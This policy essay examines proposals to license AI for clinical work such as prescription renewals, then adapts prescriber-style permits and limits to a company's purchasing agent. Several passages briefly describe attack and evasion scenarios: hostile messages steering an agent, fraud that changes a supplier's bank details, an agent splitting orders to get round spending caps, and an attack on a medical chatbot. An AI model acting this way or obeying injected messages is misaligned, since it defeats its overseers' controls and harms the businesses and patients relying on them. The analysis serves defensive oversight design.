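At the AMA's annual meeting in June, delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to the AMA. The policies also call for regulations requiring any use of AI in health care to be physician-led, Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Another new policy, described in the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, rules out physician licences for AI. In an op-ed for Utah's *Salt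 Lake Tribune*, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, wrote that patients must be able to trust that AI tools are "subject to meaningful oversight", as quoted in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026).

In October the AMA published a framework for AI agents. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the association expects AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. This leaves open the possibility that AI systems will one day have such authority, which the June wording did not. The newer position is also easier to defend. Supporters of a permanent ban could be motivated by concern for patients or for fees, but concern for fees alone does not easily explain a standard that a good enough system could meet.

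### Who should sit on a body that licenses AI

Physicians know which renewals go wrong and why, but they would lose work to a successful AI prescriber. Developers know how their software fails, but they profit from its approval. A rival developer could also gain by blocking a competitor or by setting an easy standard that its own product would later have to meet.

State agencies have interests of their own. Utah's AI office lists both protecting the public and fostering innovation among its objectives, and a pilot that ends badly would embarrass the officials who approved it. The bodies below divide these interests in different ways.

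| Body | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina dental board, at the time of the letters | Six dentists, one hygienist, one consumer | Regulated dentistry |
| Florida pharmacists' formulary committee | Three physicians, three pharmacists, one member they choose | Decides which drugs pharmacists may order |
| Utah medical board | Nine physicians, three physician assistants, two public members | Advises on AI pilots |
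| Utah AI office's health advisory group (12 named members) | Seven clinicians; five others, including a legislator and a partner in a venture firm | Advises the AI office |

Florida's committee represents two rival professions equally, but the law let it choose from only a narrow range of drugs, and pharmacists rarely used the resulting list. Equal representation alone therefore does not produce a useful rule.

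The State of Utah's slides name 12 members of its advisory group, at least three of whom work for a company or an investment firm. One of the three, Mark Sendak, is a physician who heads the health-AI company Vega Health. He also advised the medical board at its June meeting. His experience is a good reason to listen to him, and the board should record his job in its minutes. The list is partial, but nobody on it is there as a patient.

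The office also relies on outside clinicians to review individual proposals. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026), they are unpaid, need no Utah licence and have about a week to assess 20 to 50 pages. They usually give their views in a meeting. Written feedback is optional, and without it nobody can later check whether the office followed the advice. The office keeps reviewers' names confidential unless they ask for credit. Anonymity lets them criticise a company freely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether a reviewer has invested in the applicant or competes with it. The notice has no rule on conflicts of interest.

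The Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees offer a better model. Their members are mostly outside experts who must disclose their financial interests, and the agency can exclude a member with a conflict or publish a waiver explaining why it needs that person anyway. Many committees have a nonvoting industry representative, and many have a consumer representative. The committee discusses the evidence in public, and agency officials make the decision.

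A state could adapt this by separating questions of clinical expertise from decisions that everyone has a right to make. Physicians, nurse practitioners and pharmacists would list the ways a renewal can harm a patient and review a random sample of cases. Statisticians would judge whether the record supports the claimed error rate. Developers would answer questions and hand over their data but would have no vote on any product. The final vote is about how much risk is worth taking for easier access. Medical training does not settle that question, so people with no income at stake on either side should hold the majority. One model bill for licensing AI instead tries to control protectionism through its voting rule.

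Lay members may defer to the most confident expert, whereas a clinician majority would at least understand the charts. A partial remedy is to mix professions, as New Mexico does when it reviews prescribing psychologists' charts. If a physician and a pharmacist separately review the same renewals and disagree, a lay member can see that the question is open even if she cannot answer it.

Such a body would need paid members. Utah has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 proposals of 20 to 50 pages each. People willing to spend a week reading them unpaid are likely to be enthusiasts, opponents or others with an interest in the result. The state could charge each applicant a fee, as the Food and Drug Administration does for new drugs, and pay reviewers the same amount whatever they recommend.

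## Proposals to license AI as a clinical practitioner

Utah's agreements suspend rules for one company at a time but do not license AI systems. Since 2022, several groups have proposed a more permanent licence for AI, modelled on those clinicians hold. They disagree about who should grant it, what it should cover, how a system should qualify for more autonomy and who should pay when it harms a patient.

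### Nurse practitioner law applied to software

Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, took Massachusetts, Arkansas and Florida as examples of full, reduced and restricted practice and turned each regime into a rule for AI products. An independent product would need no physician, but it could perform only the functions and treat only the patients that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Under a collaborative protocol, physicians at the clinic would decide which functions to switch on and how often to check them. Under a supervisory protocol, a physician would have to approve every decision before it took effect. If a product diagnosed ear infections and prescribed antibiotics, a collaborating physician might read every tenth prescription and all those for children, while a supervising physician would read every prescription.

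The FDA would choose the level of autonomy when reviewing each product, starting from an international risk scale for medical software. Products for non-serious conditions could run independently, those for serious conditions would need at least a collaborative protocol, and those for critical conditions would always need supervision. The FDA would also consider the quality of the evidence and whether the training data represented the intended patients. The scale is based on how serious the illness is, which suits diagnosis better than prescription renewals. For example, high blood pressure usually progresses slowly, but renewing lisinopril can be fatal if the patient's potassium is high.

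The overseeing physician would have to work at the practice that uses the product, specialise in the same field and be trained to oversee it. A small-town clinic with one family doctor could not meet the specialty requirement for a product that treats skin disease. State medical boards could cancel a protocol, or bar a physician from overseeing AI, after complaints. If a product ran independently, its developer and the institution using it would probably face any lawsuit. Morrell and colleagues left open how much liability a supervising physician would share.

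### Exams and a residency

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating the AI as a trainee. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, the system would first pass national exams in defined skills, then enter a supervised pilot, or "residency", at an accredited health system. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow, as it does when it grants a surgeon privileges, and could withdraw permission if quality fell.

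The AI system would retake updated tests every year. A digital licensing board, ideally federal, could put it on probation, require a fix or revoke its licence, and would publish a database of disciplined models. The database would fill a current gap, since a company's malpractice settlement may never appear in the National Practitioner Data Bank.

Under a restricted licence, or for higher-risk functions, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable. Liability would move to the developer as the system gained autonomy in lower-risk work. This would give developers a good reason not to seek autonomy too early, but they might also prefer never to seek it and to keep selling a supervised product whose errors others are liable for. The clinician would carry the most risk when the software was least proven, and the experiments on automation bias suggest she would miss many of its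 errors. Making the developer share liability from the first patient would reduce both problems.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department, funded by developer fees. The office's certificates would bind the states, but states would still control scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Wachter and Emanuel agreed on a licence in this plan but later took opposite sides on mandatory physician review.

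In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes how licensing an AI might work at a rural health centre that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to match or beat the recent median human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. Clinicians would then review its cases at the centre. If it did well, it would get a licence for that setting, perhaps allowing it to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would need renewing every year or two.

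The exam step would probably exclude very few systems. Bressman wrote in April that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark". He would rather test for invented facts, unpredictable answers and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy matters for renewals because nearly every patient who requests one wants it approved. Most of the useful evidence in Bergman's plan would therefore come from the supervised cases, but he does not say how many there should be.

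*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a looser proposal from Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. A public-private review board might certify and decertify AI tools, with supervised practice and recertification. Google develops such tools, which raises the question of who would control the private half of the board.

### The Cicero Institute's model bill

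The most detailed text comes from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Version 2.0 of *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), dated 17 August, is a complete bill for state legislators to adapt. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that version 2.1 followed on 25 September.

The company holds the licence, which carries an autonomy level from L0 to L3. L0 is for exempt systems that companies choose to license anyway, usually to bill for their services. L1 covers advice on critical or urgent conditions when people rely on it in place of a clinician's judgement. At L2 the system acts under a human who can intervene, and at L3 it acts alone. Systems at L2 and L3 may order prescription drugs, but not controlled substances. Doctronic's first phase would fit L2, and its last would probably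 count as L3. A chatbot that only advised a patient about his blood-pressure tablets would need no licence, because the bill exempts advice on non-critical chronic conditions.

Every new licence is provisional for two years, although a company can apply to end this period early. To grant a full licence, the director of the state's licensing division must find that the system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. Nobody knows what that standard is in numbers for prescription renewals, because researchers have rarely measured how often clinicians renew a drug they should have stopped. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, similarly says nobody knows whether an algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, should be 95% accurate or whether 80% would be enough.

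During the provisional period, the director may cap the number of patients, limit the service to certain counties or conditions, and require physicians to review a set number of cases, so the service could expand in phases like Utah's. But the limits on patient numbers and location don't apply to consenting patients who live in a shortage area, cannot see a clinician in reasonable time, or have a severe illness or several chronic conditions, provided a physician refers them or attests to their need. The exempt patients would therefore include some of those most likely to be harmed.

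### The 90-day deadline

The director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the plan needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once an official swears that it meets the minimum requirements. That licence lasts 90 days or until the director decides.

The deadline addresses a real problem, since approvals in California's pilot programme have taken 18 months on average since 1990. But without a cap, a service that handled 10,000 renewals a day could complete 900,000 in 90 days. An agency is most likely to miss the deadline when it has too many applications, which is also when it is least able to monitor a service it has not examined. The FDA also has deadlines for reviewing new drugs, but a drug doesn't automatically go on sale if the agency misses one. A state that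 missed its deadline could refund the application fee instead.

### Who pays under the bill

The bill makes the company answerable to patients. When a patient reasonably relies on the service, a provider–patient relationship exists, with the legal duties that follow, so a company could not disclaim it the way Doctronic's terms once did. The company must also carry insurance, for which the bill suggests $1 million per injury and $3 million in total, and a bond of at least $50,000. A service that caused 20 injuries a year at $500,000 each, as in the earlier example, would exhaust the $3 million after six. But the bill tells the state to consider the number of patients, so a careful director could require far more.

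The bill caps damages for pain and other non-economic harm during the provisional period for companies that substantially comply with the rules, except in cases such as gross negligence. Patients harmed during this period, when the system is least proven, would get less compensation than those harmed later. If the state wants to encourage companies to enter, it could pay the difference from public funds.

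### The two-thirds vote

The bill's summary describes a board that must approve any restriction on AI providers by a two-thirds vote, while the bill itself calls the board advisory and gives the director final authority over licences and discipline. The two descriptions are compatible because the vote applies to rulemaking. The board only advises on individual licences, but the director needs the agreement of two-thirds of its members to adopt a rule that materially restricts AI providers or makes it materially harder to enter the market.

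The board's nine voting members are four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four people with expertise in fields such as AI, ethics or health administration. A restriction needs six votes, so any four members can block one, and the four clinicians cannot pass one without two others. Loosening a rule needs no vote. The governor appoints every member and can dismiss any member at any time.

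Suppose several companies' systems all renewed metformin without a recent kidney test. The director could restrict each company's provisional licence separately, but would need six votes to require the test of every company. The director would also have to provide substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that no less restrictive rule would work. Rare harms seldom produce such evidence until many patients have taken the drug. The six-vote requirement does guard against clinicians protecting their income, but it makes it easier for the industry's allies to block a rule than for clinicians to pass one. Requiring a simple majority, with conflicted members excluded, would guard against both interests.

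The bill would also stop other state boards from restricting the lawful use of a licensed AI service. A medical board in the position of Utah's would lose even its indirect influence, keeping only its power to discipline individual doctors.

| Proposal | Who licenses | What the licence covers | How autonomy grows | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrell and colleagues | FDA sets the level; state boards police the physicians | A product, for stated functions and patients | FDA reclassifies it as evidence improves | Developer and institution if independent; perhaps the physician if supervised |
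| Bressman and colleagues | Ideally a federal digital board | A system's functions, with local privileges | Exams, residency, then less supervision | Clinician and institution first, developer later |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | New federal office | A system in a particular setting | Exams, reviewed cases, regular renewal | Institution carries much of the responsibility |
| Cicero Institute | State licensing director | A company, at a set autonomy level | Two provisional years, then a full licence | Company and its insurer, with a temporary cap |

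### The Healthy Technology Act

A state licence may not be enough to let AI prescribe, because a 1951 federal provision allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law". Sara Gerke, a law professor at Illinois, told the Illinois News Bureau that the plain meaning of this phrase is a licensed human, so Utah's pilot might break federal law. The University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* summarises an article she wrote with two colleagues on whether AI prescribing makes the drugs "misbranded". Dispensing a drug without a valid prescription counts as misbranding, so pharmacies could face legal risk as well as Doctronic.

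Utah can reply that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but that answer becomes weaker once physicians stop reading most of the renewals.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), introduced in the House in January 2025, would add AI to the definition of a practitioner if a state statute authorises it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill is therefore much narrower than its reputation as a law to let AI prescribe suggests. Doctronic would fail the FDA condition, and perhaps the state one too, since Utah has only agreed not to enforce certain rules. According to Bressman, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model as of April.

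The bill had not left committee by then and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Bressman sees its existence as a sign that the law is at least unsettled. That is reasonable, though courts give little weight to bills that never passed.

### Medical practice or medical device

States regulate the practice of medicine, and the FDA regulates devices, which include software intended to diagnose or treat disease. An AI system that renews prescriptions does a task that doctors do, but it is also a product that a company sells. In *Utah launches first U.S. program allowing AI to renew medical prescriptions*, Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, sides with the states, saying the software is effectively practising medicine. He adds that the FDA could choose not to act even if it has authority, as federal agencies have done with medical marijuana.

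The comparison also shows that relying on restraint is risky, because a new administration can end it and leave a company that has built a business on it with no defence. The Cicero bill tries to give the licence a firmer legal basis by comparing AI services to tests that laboratories develop for their own use. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated such tests as devices, partly on the grounds that they are professional services. But laboratory professionals perform those tests, whereas Doctronic's system is meant eventually to decide alone. In 2016 Congress exempted some software from the device rules, mainly tools whose reasoning a clinician can check, which implies that software acting without a clinician is not exempt.

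A state statute alone cannot settle whether AI can act as a clinical practitioner, because federal law prevails where the two conflict. The Cicero bill reflects this limit in a clause under which it authorises nothing that federal law expressly prohibits.

Federal officials have also tried to limit the states' role. *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a December 2025 presidential order that aims to undo most state AI laws, issued after Congress had twice dropped similar provisions from larger bills. Bergman points out that only Congress can override state law in this way, and thinks it should do so only if it sets a real federal standard.

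### State bills for and against

Tanner reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that governors in 22 states had signed 33 by the end of July. Many of the new laws keep a person in charge. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites Maine and Arizona as examples of states with laws that restrict autonomous clinical decisions, require clinicians to tell patients about AI, or require patients' consent. Georgia forbids health insurers to refuse care based on an AI decision that no licensed provider has reviewed. In Texas, according to the AMA, a practitioner who uses AI must review all the records it creates.

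Bills to license AI have done worse. Idaho's was introduced and sent to a House committee on 25 March, according to FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026). The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would have created a board of autonomous medical practice. Nonalgorithmic reports that both bills were based on earlier versions of the Cicero text and that neither passed.

Some opposition came from people who dislike regulation. In *House Bill 945*, written for the conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) gave the bill a score of minus six and objected to a new board with 11 members chosen by the governor. The August text has a smaller, advisory board, and the institute also offers a version with none. The *Clinical AI Services Act* puts the same proposal before the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among mostly conservative state legislators.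 The act remains a draft until ALEC's members and board approve it.

### Model, version, product or company

A nurse's licence covers one person, who is still the same licensee after a training course. An AI service that renews prescriptions may combine one company's language model, another's instructions and a third's drug database. Any of these can change overnight, so it is less clear whether a licence would still cover the same system.

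Licensing the underlying model would let one exam cover many products. But the same model can be safe in one service and dangerous in another that asks patients worse questions or cannot see their prescriptions. Bergman makes a related objection to federal reviews of powerful models, saying that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Mindgard's attack on Doctronic's public chatbot is an example, since Doctronic says its Utah service has controls the chatbot lacks.

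Licensing one version of an AI system covers exactly what the examiners tested, but every change would need a new licence, even a correction that would stop patients being harmed. Licensing the product, meaning the model with its instructions, drug list and data connections, fits the risk better, but the product can keep its name while its contents change. Licensing the company puts the duty on a party that can pay damages and lose the right to operate. It also lets the company's good record with one system add credibility to its next.

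A state could license the company, which would be responsible for harm, and approve each product for a list of tasks and drugs. Each version would have to pass a test suited to what had changed before the service could run it.

Existing proposals are weak on how to reassess AI systems after they change. The annual exams that Bressman and colleagues suggest would test only one version in 12 if the developer updated its product monthly. Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA review a learning system again only if a change fell outside the plan the agency had approved and also led to a new intended use. A replacement model that did the same job less safely might not trigger another review. The FDA's rule for ordinary cleared devices is broader and calls for a new submission when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

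The Cicero bill limits a company to acts consistent with the specifications it filed, so a completely different model should need a new filing. But the bill has no explicit rule on retesting, and a director who wrote one might need those six votes. The bill requires companies to keep a snapshot of every version for two years so that auditors can replay a decision, but this excludes components the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model, which may be the part that caused the mistake. The bill also requires insurance to last a year longer than the state's deadline for malpractice suits, so where that deadline is two years or more, a company can delete a snapshot while the insurance is still in force.

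### What to retest after an update

Marking 30,000 test renewals costs about $375,000 at the rates used earlier. Repeating that after every monthly update would cost $4.5 million a year, which only a large service could afford.

Comparing the new version with the old one costs less than a full test. The developer runs both on the same 30,000 past renewals, and physicians mark only the cases in which the two disagree. If they disagree on 2%, physicians mark 600 cases, which costs $7,500. The comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, so it is useful only after a full test. Language models can also give different answers to the same case, so the developer should run each version several times to separate a real change from chance.

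The right test depends on what changed, because past cases can't show the effect of rewording the interview.

| Change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| One drug added to a list of 190 | Past cases involving that drug, and a check of its 190 new pairings |
| New wording in the patient interview | A silent run beside a working clinic |
| New underlying model | A comparison on past cases, then a silent run |
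| Urgent fix for a dangerous fault | Release at once, with physicians approving every affected renewal until the comparison is done |

Licensing an AI as a clinical practitioner does not work if the supplier can change the model without warning. A company that rents a model should have a contract that fixes the version and requires the supplier to give notice before retiring it. The state should ask to see that contract before granting a licence.

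### Objections to a licence

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call Bressman and colleagues' proposal a "clever thought experiment" in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They welcome its flexibility but raise three difficulties. A central regulator would still have to check for a model's particular dangers before release, nobody has settled who is responsible for errors, and medical boards may lack the expertise to judge AI.

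The proposals already address the first difficulty, since Bressman and colleagues keep the FDA's review before release and Bergman's group wants a new federal office. Legislators can settle liability by statute, as the Cicero bill tries to do, even if its cap is a mistake. Finding expertise is harder because fifty state boards would compete for the same few specialists, which is a good argument for testing systems once, nationally, with developers paying.

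If Congress set every detail of a single national licence, however, economists could no longer compare states with different rules, as they did for nurse practitioners. Bergman's division of labour would preserve some of that variation, because states could still set their own rules on supervision and scope while relying on the same federal test.

The 11 organisations whose July letter Public Citizen published have a more basic objection. They write that no AI system "assumes professional ethical duties", and they want a licensed clinician to meaningfully review each patient's circumstances. But a company can owe legal duties without having a conscience, as hospitals do, so an AI system's lack of a conscience doesn't rule out a licence. Requiring individual review would prevent AI systems from practising independently, however good they became. Chevon Rariy, a physician who advises the FDA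 on digital health, told Craven that clinicians are too stretched to audit every output.

The letter is more persuasive about language. It warns that phrases such as "AI doctor" mislead patients, and a licence could mislead them further by suggesting that the state has judged the software equal to a physician. The Cicero bill requires independent services to tell patients that they have no routine human oversight. Calling the licence a permit would also help. The letter also asks companies to record what the system relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded, and any of these proposals could adopt that requirement at once.

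*Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) suggests modelling AI regulation on the federal rules for medical laboratories instead of comparing AI with clinicians. Each place that uses AI would have to show that it works there, much as a laboratory must show that a test works with its own equipment and staff. Federal rules also require many laboratories to analyse samples whose contents the inspectors know. Inspectors could check a renewal service in the same way, by regularly sending it invented patients who should be refused. This check would work regardless of the software's legal status or version.

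## Applying the same limits to AI agents outside medicine

Most AI agents do work that no licensing law covers, so the companies that use them decide what limits to set. Suppose a furniture maker wants an AI agent to take over the routine orders its staff place for packaging, screws, cleaning products and office supplies, about 1,000 a month at an average of $400 each. The company could write the agent a permit modelled on the rules for a new prescriber.

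### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to its user.

| Level | User's role | How the company would buy boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A buyer does the buying and asks the agent for help, such as a price comparison |
| 2 | Collaborator | The buyer and the agent share the work, and the buyer can take over at any time |
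| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the buying and asks for the buyer's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the buyer only when it is stuck or an order needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the buyer can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. Prescribing law makes a similar distinction, because a formulary limits which drugs a nurse practitioner can order and supervision limits how much she can decide alone. A company needs both kinds of limit. An agent that asks before every payment but has the bank account password is more dangerous than one that buys paper clips unsupervised.

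*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five levels to help sort agents by risk. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. Once a company had set them up, six of the business products often ran at levels 3 to 5. For example, they started work when an email arrived, without anyone's involvement. Bounded decision rights are therefore already common outside medicine.

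*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a different scale, which separates the power to act alone within set limits from the power to pass authority on to other agents. The furniture maker's agent needs to act alone within set limits but has no obvious need to pass on its authority.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which are not yet in use. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent never acts above a stated level of autonomy. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, the tools or the setting, though renewal could be faster for minor changes.

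To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then add human help until it reached a set score. Suppose the furniture maker wants 98 of 100 past requests handled correctly. The agent handles 93 correctly alone and 99 when a buyer approves or rejects the orders it flags, so it belongs at level 4. The test is a useful measure of how much help an agent needs. The certificate is less informative, because an agent can ask for approval at the right moments and still order the wrong boxes.

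### Proof of who sent the agent

A pharmacist can look up the prescriber named on an order. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar check for websites dealing with AI agents. It uses three linked digital tokens, which are small files that software can check. One identifies the person the agent acts for, and another identifies the agent. The person signs the third, which links the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to cancel it. A box supplier could check all three before accepting an agent's order.

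South and colleagues also explain why a company shouldn't rely on limits written in ordinary language. If the head of purchasing tells the agent to use "our usual suppliers" and buy "nothing expensive", the model has to interpret her words, and a hostile message may change its interpretation. They suggest having a language model translate such instructions into exact rules for her to correct and approve. Here the rules might be a list of 60 suppliers and a limit of $2,000 an order, which ordinary software can enforce.

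*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that companies already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. It describes a "delegation envelope" inside which an agent may act alone. At the boundary the agent must ask, and outside the envelope it must hand the case over or do nothing. In a version for uncertain cases, the agent may act only if the estimated probability that an action meets every condition is above a threshold, which rises with the stakes. The furniture maker might require 95% for $200 of tape and 99.9% for $2,000 of screws.

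The thresholds are only as good as the agent's confidence estimates. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that language models tend to be overconfident. An agent that reports 99.9% confidence but is right only 90% of the time would pass far too many bad orders. The company should use low estimates to send orders to a buyer but never let a high estimate override a fixed limit.

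### What is already in use

The tools for identifying agents are more developed than certificates. South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, the widely used protocol that lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without their password. Companies can already use OAuth for agents, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the federal standards agency. But the post reports that people commonly share their passwords with agents instead. If the head of purchasing did that, the company's records could not show whether she or the agent had placed an order.

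Outside a company's own systems, AI agents do not identify themselves consistently. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 products published stable identifiers that a website could check, while six imitated an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed each request so that the website could confirm its source. Four products stopped for a person's approval at risky steps such as logging in or paying.

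Common standards will take longer. In February, NIST asked basic questions, such as how a company might identify agents on its network, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Identiverse's conference notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses and that a project to demonstrate such methods is still only planned. In August, Doug Cossa, a federal intelligence official, said the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

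### A permit for the purchasing agent

The furniture maker should first ask whether it needs an agent. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that teams write down why an agent is better than something simpler. A fixed rule that reorders boxes when fewer than 500 remain would do part of this job without AI. The agent is justified where it has to compare quotes or read a supplier's message about a delay.

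If the company goes ahead, the permit could look like this:

| Prescriber's tool | Purchasing agent's permit |
|---|---|
| Formulary | Packaging, screws, cleaning products and office supplies, from 60 approved suppliers |
| Limits on quantity | $2,000 an order, $5,000 a supplier each week, $120,000 a week in total |
| Hard stops | New supplier, changed bank details, price more than 10% above the last one, more than twice the usual quantity, conflicting records, or a request for a person |
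| Supervised period | A buyer approves every order until the agent has completed 300 in each category without a serious mistake, then checks 10% each month |
| Prescriber of record | The head of purchasing, who signs the permit for 12 months |
| Pharmacist | The accounts department pays only if the order, the delivery and the invoice match |
| Discipline | Full review after any missed hard stop; suspension after an order that bypasses the limits, an unannounced change of model or a missing log |

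An agent could get around the limit on each order by splitting a $9,000 order into five of $1,800. The weekly limit for each supplier would block the third. Two copies of the agent could still break that limit if each saw $2,000 left and spent $1,500 at the same moment. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) solve this by having the software set the money aside before it approves either order. The method is sound, though they work for ChainIT, which sells such a system.

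As with Utah's drug lists, the limits should be kept in separate software that never reads the agent's conversations. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a different design, in which the agent looks up the company's rules and reasons about them before acting. In one scenario, the agent sends a $45,000 order to a manager because it exceeds a $10,000 threshold. In another, a hostile message tries to steer the agent towards an unregistered supplier, but the agent picks a registered one. Having the agent check the rules is useful, but a hostile message might also mislead it about what they require.

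The head of purchasing also has to understand what she approves. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an approval does not count if the person cannot follow what they are approving. She should see a line such as "9,000 boxes, three times the usual quantity, $1,800", along with the reason the agent stopped. Blackburn and colleagues would tie her approval to the exact transaction, so that it lapses if anyone changes the amount or the account afterwards. The log should record who approved and what they saw. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which also uses a purchasing agent as its example, describes a weak log that shows only that an approval happened.

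### How much review the orders need

If a buyer earns $40 an hour and takes three minutes to check an order, checking all 1,000 orders in a month costs $2,000. If 1% of the orders are wrong and each costs $100 to fix, the mistakes cost $1,000 a month. Checking every order would then cost twice what it saved, even if the buyer caught every mistake, while checking a 10% sample would cost $200.

The supervised period covers 1,200 orders, or about five weeks' work if the four categories are equally busy. After 300 orders in one category without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be about 1%, by the same calculation as for renewals. That rate would be far too high for a blood thinner. The furniture maker can accept it because the permit limits the loss on any one order to $2,000 and most of the goods can be returned.

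If a fraudster persuades the agent to change the bank details of a supplier that the company pays $20,000 a month, the company would lose as much in one month as it does in 20 months of ordinary mistakes. Checking a sample of orders wouldn't reveal the fraud because every order would look normal. A change of bank details is therefore a hard stop, and somebody in accounts should confirm it by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

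The agent must have no part in the payment check, because an agent that both places orders and approves the invoices is checking its own work. Agents can attempt to match invoices to orders and deliveries, and *AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests them on this with six invoices, one of which no longer matches after a late correction to the delivery record. At the furniture maker, a warehouse worker counts the boxes, and software that the agent cannot change compares the count with the order and the bill. The worker has seen the boxes, which is better evidence than most pharmacists get about a renewal.

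Withdrawal should be quick and partly automatic. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's permissions when its record suddenly worsens or its behaviour looks suspicious. The furniture maker should test the off-switch before it signs the permit. Staufer and colleagues found four products that could run by themselves but had no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent at once.

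### What medicine has that most fields lack

The permit was fairly easy to write because purchasing already has approved suppliers, agreed prices and a separate accounts department. Many other jobs have none of these.

The people who write a formulary start with drugs that the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed and whose common side effects are on the label. Nobody publishes a label for the actions of an agent that answers complaints or changes settings on a company's computers. The company would have to make its own list of actions, giving the worst loss each could cause, whether anyone could undo it and how often staff get it wrong. The agent could take only the actions on the list.

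Courts judge a prescriber against what a competent colleague would have done. A company can apply a similar standard to an AI purchasing agent by leaving a random 5% of orders to its human buyers. Another buyer would then grade those orders and a sample of the agent's without knowing which were which. Handling these orders also keeps the buyers in practice in case the agent has to stop.

A pharmacist usually works for a different business from the prescriber and holds her own licence, so she can refuse an order without asking the prescriber's boss. The accounts clerk at the furniture maker has the same boss as the head of purchasing and needs the company's backing to say no. Other jobs have no one in the pharmacist's position. An email, for example, goes straight to its recipient. The nearest substitute is a delay. The company could hold outgoing messages for an hour while someone checks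 a sample, and keep deleted files for 30 days.

Medicine also keeps records of harm, in malpractice reports, disciplinary decisions and death certificates, and researchers can use these to compare prescribers even though they are incomplete. A furniture maker that loses $20,000 because of an agent has no general duty to tell anyone, so the next company to use the same agent learns nothing from the loss. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a fault in one company's agent is quite likely to be in another's. The developers of 25 of these products had published no results from their own safety tests.

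Insurers or a trade association could collect loss reports that include the agent's identity and version. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that identifiers would let investigators link the work of several sub-agents to the agent that created them, and let others act against whichever agent is causing harm. It also warns that someone could steal an identifier, so a report would need some proof that the named agent was involved.

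The furniture maker pays for most of its purchasing agent's mistakes, so a sensible company will write most of the purchasing permit out of self-interest. In Utah, patients bear the harm from a bad prescription renewal, and the company that runs the service may never hear of it. An agent that rejects job applicants is closer to the medical case, because the people it wrongly rejects rarely find out why. So outside rules are more necessary for hiring than for purchasing.

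### Work that nobody can score quickly

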